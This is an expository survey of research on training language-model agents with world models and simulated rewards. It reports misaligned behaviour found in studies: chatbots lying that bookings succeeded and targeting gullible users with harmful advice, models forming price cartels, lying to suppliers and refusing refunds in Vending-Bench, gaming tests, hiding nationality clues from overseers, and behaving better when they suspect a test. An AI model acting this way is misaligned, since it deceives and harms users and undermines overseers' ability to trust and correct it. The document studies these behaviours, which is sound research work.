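When a language model works as a shopping assistant or handles complaints for an airline, its environment consists of web pages, software tools and people's messages. The state is text, such as the current page or the conversation so far, and the action is a click, a call to a tool or a reply. A world model for such an agent predicts the text that will follow an action. Given a honey shop's order page and a click on "Buy", it might predict a confirmation page, or an error message because the customer hasn't entered an address.

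The world model is usually a language model too, so it starts training with a good deal of general knowledge, such as the fact that knives tend to be in kitchens. It has much less knowledge of any one company's tools or customers, and has to learn about them from records.

### Rewarding correct predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning* (RWML) is a training stage that rewards the agent for predicting the results of its actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft and Dartmouth College, tests it on two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the household simulator, the agent does tasks such as finding a knife and putting it on a side table. In tau-squared Bench (τ²-Bench), the agent does customer service for a shop, a phone company or an airline, using software tools to look up and change records while it talks to a customer.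 Another language model plays the customer, who can also act, for example by restarting a phone.

The training stage has five steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times. Nobody needs to record whether it succeeded.
2. The researchers cut the attempts into single steps, each with the history so far, the action and the text that the environment returned. They drop most of the steps that are easy to predict.
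3. The agent receives the history and the action, reasons about what will happen, and writes the text it expects.
4. An embedding model, a network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, compares the prediction with the real text. If they are close enough, the agent earns a reward.
5. GRPO then makes the reasoning that led to good predictions more likely.

With $E$ for the embedding model, $\hat s_{t+1}$ for the predicted text and $s_{t+1}$ for the real one, the reward is

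$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s_{t+1}),\, E(s_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.2 on ALFWorld and 0.4 for customers' replies, which are harder to predict. Suppose the honey agent predicts that a hotel will ask for a discount on fifty jars, and the hotel writes, "Could you do better on price if we took 50?" Few of the words match, but if the cosine is 0.85, the distance is 0.15, which is below 0.4, so the agent gets the reward.

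Embeddings work less well for the structured records that software tools return, because one missing field may barely change the embedding. The researchers used a measure of word overlap for these records instead.

Unlike Dreamer, the agent doesn't practise on imagined rollouts. The prediction stage changes the same network that later chooses the actions, and ordinary training on task success follows. The success rates are averages of three runs:

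| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task success only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Adding the prediction stage raised scores by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench compared with training on task success alone. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the gains are probably not due to chance. On τ²-Bench, training on prediction alone did about as well as training on task success. This may be because the benchmark has only 178 training tasks, and each attempt provides many steps to predict but only one success or failure.

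Training on the same data but rewarding only correctly formatted output raised success by just 2.1 points on ALFWorld and 0.3 on τ²-Bench, so exposure to the environment alone doesn't explain RWML's gains. RWML also reduced the share of faulty tool calls on τ²-Bench from 25% to 9%.

The similarity score is still a proxy for understanding. In one example, the agent had to find a knife and predicted one on a kitchen counter, among other cutlery. The counter held forks, spoons and two butter knives, which ALFWorld treats as a different object. Two people therefore checked predictions without knowing which model had made them, and accepted a prediction only if it contained everything that mattered for the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench. The automatic reward gave higher figures after training, 76% and 74%, but both measures improved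 greatly.

When a language model replaced the embedding model and scored predictions from 0 to 1, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, below the untrained agent's 13.0%. The language model had given high scores to predictions that showed little understanding of the environment.

### Predicting while learning the task

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, do without a separate stage. Their agent learns from task success and from two prediction exercises at the same time. In the first, it predicts the next text from the current text and the action. In the second, called inverse dynamics, it receives the texts before and after an action and works out what the action was. Training minimises

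$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_{\text{SP}}(t)\, L_{\text{SP}} + \lambda_{\text{ID}}(t)\, L_{\text{ID}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss for task success and the other two measure errors in predicting states and actions. The weights $\lambda$ start at 0.1 or 0.2 and fade to zero, so that the agent first learns how the environment works and later concentrates on succeeding. The exercises reuse attempts that the agent makes anyway.

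With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EnvRL raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 77.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, it raised the rate from 56.8% to 67.0%. Some gains, such as 2.5 points on WebShop with a larger model, were within the variation between runs. But Wang and colleagues tested two model sizes and two training methods on both benchmarks, and EnvRL improved the results in all eight cases.

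The RWML and EnvRL results seem to conflict on whether an agent should learn to predict the next state word for word. In the RWML experiments, training on word-for-word prediction before task training cut ALFWorld success from 13.0% to 2.8%, and success was no better after task training either. EnvRL also predicts word for word, yet removing its state prediction lowered ALFWorld success from 77.4% to 71.9%. The results probably differ because EnvRL gives prediction a small weight beside task success and then fades it out. Keeping the weights constant lowered scores by three to four points.

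Both teams also trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. RWML gained 6.9 points and EnvRL gained 2.8, although their training settings differed.

### Practising in a generated environment

RWML and EnvRL still need an environment to act in, and live websites are poorly suited to practice because an agent might permanently delete something and nobody can reset the site for another attempt. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which replaces the environment with a language model. For each action, this simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar steps from past records. It reasons about what the action would do, then writes the next page as a short list of products and buttons. It also supplies the reward, which is 1 if it judges the task complete and 0 otherwise.

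The simulator also generates new tasks by varying those that the agent sometimes solves, favoring tasks with a high variance in reward. Four successes in eight attempts give a variance of 0.25, one success gives 0.11, and eight successes or eight failures give 0. This suits GRPO, which can't learn from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Without new tasks, the success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

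Chen and colleagues trained three language models with two methods. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, including WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing:

| Where the agent trained | Steps in the benchmark | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark itself | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the benchmark | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

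The combination in the last row used 94% fewer steps in the benchmark and did better. But the simulator was trained on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded attempts per benchmark. Counting these, at about ten steps each, adds 36,000 to 52,000 steps and reduces the saving to roughly 30–50%. Developers can reuse such records, though, and some of them were already public.

The WebArena result is less impressive than the paper's text suggests. The text gives success rates above 30% for agents trained only in DreamGym, but the results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The agent in the table above solved 15 of the 165 test tasks instead of 10. Training on the websites themselves was also at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues could run only four servers and the benchmark sometimes scored attempts wrongly. The simulator, by contrast, had learned from successful attempts by some of the best agents on WebArena's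 public leaderboard.

"Transfer to real tasks" here means transfer to the three benchmarks, two of which are themselves simulators. Agents that practised on simulated shopping also did fairly well on WebArena, but skills from either web benchmark transferred poorly to ALFWorld's household tasks.

Chen and colleagues argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic if it is varied and informative and gets causes and effects right. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Each agent was trained in one of four environments and tested in the other three. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld resembles the laboratory much more. Agents trained on ALFWorld did worst in unfamiliar environments, so a gain on ALFWorld may not predict much improvement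 elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves in the real environment. It equals the improvement in the simulator, minus a penalty for large changes to the policy, minus

$$2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state (half the L1 distance used earlier). Like the simulation lemma, the theorem guarantees little for long tasks. In the earlier example of the returning customer, the deduction is 1.8 when $\gamma$ = 0.9 and the highest possible return is 10, but 198 when $\gamma$ = 0.99 and the highest possible return is 100. The theorem allows the simulator to omit irrelevant details such as page layout, but its predictions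 still have to be accurate.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Advice is harder to reward than a completed task, because its value depends on what happens after the conversation ends. A customer may be delighted when a chatbot recommends a cheap television and says it has 8K resolution, and only discover at home that it doesn't. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) found that training on ratings given at the end of the conversation encourages this kind of deception. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a world model simulates what the customer does and what results. The rater judges the advice after seeing that outcome.

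The rater's estimate of the benefit $U$ depends on what they believe about the state of the world $s$, such as the television's true resolution:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)]$$

In foresight, $b$ is the belief that the rater formed during the conversation, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making false claims. In hindsight, $P_W$ is the world model's belief. This protects against deception only if the world model doesn't receive the chatbot's claims, since they could mislead it too. Without those claims, the world model can still be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't raise its rating by lying about them.

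Liang and colleagues used a large language model as both rater and world model during training. They measured the customer's true benefit as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When one chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction score was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcomes, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was +0.18. When the much smaller chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit was still +0.12.

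Two hundred people then tested the two finished chatbots by shopping for imaginary products. At first, they were about equally satisfied with both, with scores of 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight ratings. After they learned whether their purchase met their needs, the scores were 2.65 and 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second. This is good evidence that simulated consequences can improve advice to real people, although the outcome was easy to simulate because it depended mainly on whether a product had a certain feature.

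Hindsight helps only with consequences that the rater sees. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a $770 one that also had adjustable racks. During training, raters had seen only how the chosen product turned out, so they couldn't notice a better one.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops $N$ steps after the advice, its estimate of how much better one answer is than another can be wrong by up to

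$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the error can be as large as 4.3 after a week and 0.38 after 30 days. Both figures assume that the simulated days are accurate.

### Biology models as soft checkers

Biologists often want to know whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another, but laboratory tests are slow and expensive. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues instead used a biology model's predictions to train rBio, a language model that answers such questions. Under this method, which they call *soft verification*, if the biology model gives an effect an 80% probability, rBio receives a reward of 0.8 for answering "yes" and 0.2 for answering "no". A laboratory result would give a reward of 1 or 0.

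GRPO removes much of the information in the biology model's confidence because it scales credits by the spread of the rewards. If the language model answers "yes" twice and "no" twice, rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 become credits of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. The confidence affects a question's credits only if another part of the reward, such as points for formatting, also differs between the answers.

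The main checker was a small neural network fitted to laboratory results from three types of cell. Istrate and colleagues used its predictions for a fourth type as rewards to train rBio, then tested rBio on real results from that type. On two measures of accuracy, rBio roughly matched versions trained directly on laboratory data. It did better on a third because it found more of the real effects. The method can reduce the need for experiments on a new type of cell, but it relies on experiments on other types.

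*Reasoning with cells*, by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which developed rBio, acknowledges that soft rewards could teach a model to be wrong and that rBio's expertise is limited to changes in gene activity. *VCWorld*, which presents another cell simulator, says that the quality and coverage of the data limit how well existing models of this kind generalise.

### Is a predicted consequence a grounded reward?

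Strictly speaking, a reward predicted by a world model isn't grounded, because a grounded reward comes from a measured consequence. Silver and Sutton are less strict, since one of their examples uses the strength of a material in a simulator. In practice, how closely the prediction depends on measurements matters more. Istrate and colleagues fitted their checker to laboratory results and tested the model they trained with it on other laboratory results. In DreamGym, a language model generates the events and also judges whether the agent succeeded, and that judgment is the reward.

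RWML rewards an agent for correctly predicting what the environment will return, so an agent that correctly predicts that its rude email will lose a customer earns the full reward. The agent learns what its actions lead to, but it needs another reward to learn which consequences are worth pursuing.

A simulated consequence can also repeat a prejudgement. If the honey shop's owner has never charged more than £9 because she is sure nobody would pay more, a world model trained on her records may predict that customers will refuse higher prices. The simulated result would seem to confirm her mistaken belief. The same problem affects simulated customers who buy or vote.

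Text gives agents another way to exploit a world model. An agent might learn to write "the order has gone through" because the simulator tends to accept it. The judge's failure in the RWML experiments suggests that this is a real danger. Liang and colleagues avoid it by withholding the chatbot's claims from the world model, but DreamGym's simulator has to receive the agent's actions to respond to them.

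DreamGym's results suggest that collecting at least some real outcomes is worthwhile. On WebShop and ALFWorld, adding 5,000 steps in the benchmark raised success in all twelve comparisons, by an average of seven points. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but those steps also let the agent unlearn tricks that worked only in the simulator.

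## Simulated businesses and audiences: pursuing profit, sales and votes

Language models can simulate customers and voters as well as web pages. Researchers can therefore train an agent with sales or votes as the reward without involving the public, and check whether it becomes less honest as it gets better at winning. Other researchers take models that are already trained and tell them to make as much money as they can in a simulated business. These tests show how models pursue profit when told to, whatever rewards their developers used to train them, but only the training experiments show how rewarding sales changes a model.

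### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They presented the paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its title refers to an essay about competition that makes everyone give up things they value.

In the sales task, training works like this:

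1. The model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes two pitches, each after some reasoning. Its instructions tell it to stay true to the description.
2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using a different biography for each. Every customer comments on the pitches and picks one.
3. The model trains on the pitch that most customers picked, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other pitch is thrown away.

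This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried a version they call text feedback, which trains the model to predict the customers' comments as well. Both minimise

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

where $a$ is the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two pitches, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the winner and $t_i$ is customer $i$'s comment. Rejection fine-tuning sets $\lambda$ to 0 and text feedback sets it to 1. If 14 of 20 customers choose the honey pitch that mentions wildflower meadows, rejection fine-tuning makes the whole pitch more likely. With text feedback, the model also learns that several customers liked the meadows.

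For the other two tasks, the models worked from biographies of candidates for the US Congress and from news articles. Each task had 1,024 texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

GPT-4o then checked the messages and flagged sales pitches that would probably be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source text. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. Separate checks covered populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

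El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above 50%, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The increases in dishonesty are relative to low starting rates. In the sales and election pairs, the two figures come from different training runs, as the table shows.

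| Task | Model and method | Gain over a tie (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
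| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The evidence on sales is weak. A 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing means about 27 flagged pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, and chance alone typically produces differences of about seven. The increase in Qwen's flagged social media posts, from 17 to 49, is much too large to be due to chance. But Llama's rate on the same task fell while its engagement rose. Both models ended with around 5% of their posts flagged, so whether the rate rose or fell may have depended on where each model started.

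The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of five checks, two models and two methods. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and education instead of a biography, the share rose in only 13 of 20. Deceptive pitches and populist language increased in every case, but invented numbers in election statements were no more common on average. The checker seems fairly reliable, since its verdicts matched human ones on 88 of 100 messages.

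A bigger problem is that the simulated customers choose from the pitches alone and never receive the product. One pitch made up a silicone watch case, but no customer could return the product or leave a bad review. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' work, customers were happy with a chatbot until they learned what they had bought. El and Zou note that real people can check facts and may punish invented ones, which could reduce the effect. GPT-4o-mini also plays all twenty customers, so an agent may partly be learning which pitches that model tends to choose.

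The models had instructions to be truthful throughout, but these didn't reliably prevent the increase. The reward depended only on winning, so it did nothing to discourage false details that helped a model win.

### Learning which users to manipulate

An earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found much stronger effects. The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B as the chatbot and repeatedly trained it on simulated users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions to its latest conversations.

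In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told of an error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. They gave it a thumbs up before they had tried to travel. In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs up if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. It learned to do so within a few rounds.

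Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the support setting respond this way. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest sensible advice. This maximises the reward, because each group gets the answer it rates highly. It also makes the problem hard to find, since a tester who poses as an ordinary user sees nothing wrong. The chatbot still behaved this way when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

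Two remedies worked poorly. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the support setting. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was much worse at flagging this as harmful.

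The experiments show that training can find a small group of users who reward bad behaviour, if such a group exists. They don't measure how many real users do so, because Williams and colleagues wrote some of the simulated users to reward it. They also describe one of their settings, in which harmful choices turn out well for the user, as unrealistic. The models are now old and small, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI later had trouble with ChatGPT flattering real users.

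### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, studies what models do when their instructions put profit first. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the model can't pay this for more than ten days in a row.

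A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, but each is scored separately.

Andon Labs tells the models to pursue profit and scores them on this balance, but doesn't train them on it. If a model lies to a supplier, the lying must therefore come from its earlier training or from how it interprets the instructions. The benchmark can show whether models that people already use will break rules to reach a financial target, but not that training on profit makes models dishonest. *Moloch's Bargain* tries to show this for training on sales.

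### Cartels and invented quotes

Many models form price cartels in simulated businesses, though not consistently from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models but also earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other, internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

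In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Even so, it earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, and it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

Claude Opus 5 did better financially, averaging a balance of $11,182 when it ran a machine alone. It broke its agreements in the Arena, where it competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also paid its customers just $8.54 in refunds over six games.

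One of the broken agreements shows why such deals rarely last. The models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. It then charged $2.14 itself, giving up one cent of profit per bottle, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. As Сизов (2026) describes in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, the models could complain to a simulated head office, but it always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. A market with real regulators might discourage some of this behaviour.

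The picture changed again in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This matters because models often misremember prices. The balances below are averages for models running a machine alone:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
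|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Opus 5.5's lies could be elaborate. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. In another, a supplier matched a quote that the model had invented.

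GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so a model doesn't have to be dishonest to do well in this simulation. But a lie that gets a lower quote from a supplier still raises profit, and training on the final balance would reward that lie along with everything else in a profitable run. Comparing different models can't separate the effect of lying from skill at running a business, so the fact that Opus 4.8 earned less than its less honest predecessors doesn't show that honesty lowers profit either.

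### Do the models think it is a game?

An obvious objection is that nobody gets hurt in a simulation. People bluff at poker without becoming dishonest at work, and a model that recognises the simulation might likewise be treating it as a game. Fable 5's reasoning partly supports this. It considered skipping a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, one of Andon Labs' cofounders replied that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but it is less clear that models can. That is a fair argument against dismissing the results, but it doesn't show that the models would behave the same way in a real business. The instructions may also encourage ruthless behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, says that the Arena instructions given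 to Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but the rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task.

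Anthropic's own audits face the same difficulty. TechFeed points out that the company had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models days before Andon Labs published its results. The audits and the Arena put models in different situations, so both findings could be right. In 43% of audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

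Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have affected how it ran its business in the vending simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th. Its score may therefore be a poor measure of how well it would run a real machine. High scores don't guarantee success in real businesses either. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all 15 lost money when three newer models ran them with real cash in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

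So the simulation can show that a model is able to fix prices and sometimes will, but it may do so more or less often in real shops. This objection applies less to the training experiments, because training strengthens the behaviour that persuades the simulated customers, however the model regards them.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

One way to keep an agent from learning to scheme for a later reward is to stop giving it credit for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the method that Byrnes contrasts with Silver and Sutton's proposal.

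Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the actions with the highest expected return. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces all later ones with an overseer's opinion, so in state $s_t$ the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer considers promising.

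Suppose the honey agent first writes a customer survey, then serves the customers, and earns their average rating as a reward. A fair survey leads to a rating of 0.6 and a slanted one to a rating of 1.0. The owner doesn't notice the slant, but she gives the slanted survey 0.7 for usefulness and the fair one 0.8, because the slanted survey's questions seem a bit vague. Ordinary training without discounting adds the owner's score to the customers' rating, so the slanted survey gets 1.7 and the fair one 1.4. Under MONA, the customers' rating doesn't count towards the choice of survey, so the fair one scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.7. The owner doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as she has no reason to prefer the slanted survey.

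Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems. Gemini first wrote ten tests for a program, and another language model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so a program could pass by always giving that answer. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scores, and the pattern appeared across ten training runs of each.

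The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers artificially created room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer.

A second experiment is more directly relevant to rewards based on outcomes. The model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to approve them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues about nationality in the tone of its summaries. MONA prevented this as long as approval of a summary was based on a judgement of the summary itself. When the researchers instead based that approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden clues came back.

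For MONA to work, then, the overseer's approval mustn't depend on results, even simulated ones. The overseer has to prejudge the agent's actions, which is what Silver and Sutton want to get away from. The agent therefore has little reason to learn brilliant plans that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and which an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn.

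MONA also scored lower than ordinary training in the loan task, where it did about as well as possible without using nationality. Ordinary training's extra score came from cheating, but a developer who sees only the scores can't tell cheating from a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for agents that could hide what they were doing. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and fix. In their example of hidden reward hacking, an agent rewarded for profit discovers that it can make money by sending ransomware. A simple scanner catches it at first, but if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a training signal, the agent may learn to compress the harmful code so that the scanner misses it.

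MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that earn a reward in a single step. It might remove the incentive for an agent to propose a truce so that it can undercut its rivals a week later, because that takes several steps. But an agent needs only one step to invent a silicone case in a sales pitch or to claim falsely that a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues' approach, which shows raters the consequences before they judge, is better suited to such lies. However, it makes training depend on outcomes again, which MONA is designed to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have people or other AI systems help the overseer spot the lie in advance.

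## Resolved forecasts and laboratory measurements as rewards

Simulated customers respond at once, but real ones might respond differently. Forecasting can supply real outcomes just as quickly, because developers can ask a language model to predict events that happened after its training data ended and look up the results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model released in April 2025 has to forecast the answer, but developers can score it immediately using old news reports, so training on thousands of such questions takes days instead of years.

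### The Brier score

Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to a yes-or-no event, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* is the squared error $(p-y)^2$. Lower is better, so developers use its negative as the reward. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Say a hotel has a 70% chance of renewing its honey order. An honest forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the hotel renews and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A bolder forecast of 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If $q$ is the true probability, then

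$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model can't change the second term, which is due to chance. The first is zero only if $p = q$, so honest probabilities earn the highest reward on average. Statisticians call scores with this property *strictly proper*.

A single result can still reward the wrong forecast. The hotel renews seven times out of ten, and each time it does, a forecast of 90% earns more than the correct forecast of 70%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a die, where the correct forecast of 1/6 for a six never earns the maximum reward. Honest forecasts are reliably rewarded only over many questions. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. The *calibration error* is the average gap between its probabilities and the real frequencies.

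Developers can avoid some of this luck by rewarding the model for matching the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The 2026 post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes starting with prices, because they are less random, and then switching to real results, because prices introduce limits and biases. The price is usually a well-informed judgement, but it is made before the outcome is known, and a model trained to match it isn't rewarded for learning where the crowd is wrong.

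### Learning from Polymarket

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that software generated from sources such as news articles. For each market question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave the model headlines from before that date. They trained on each question once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the answers.

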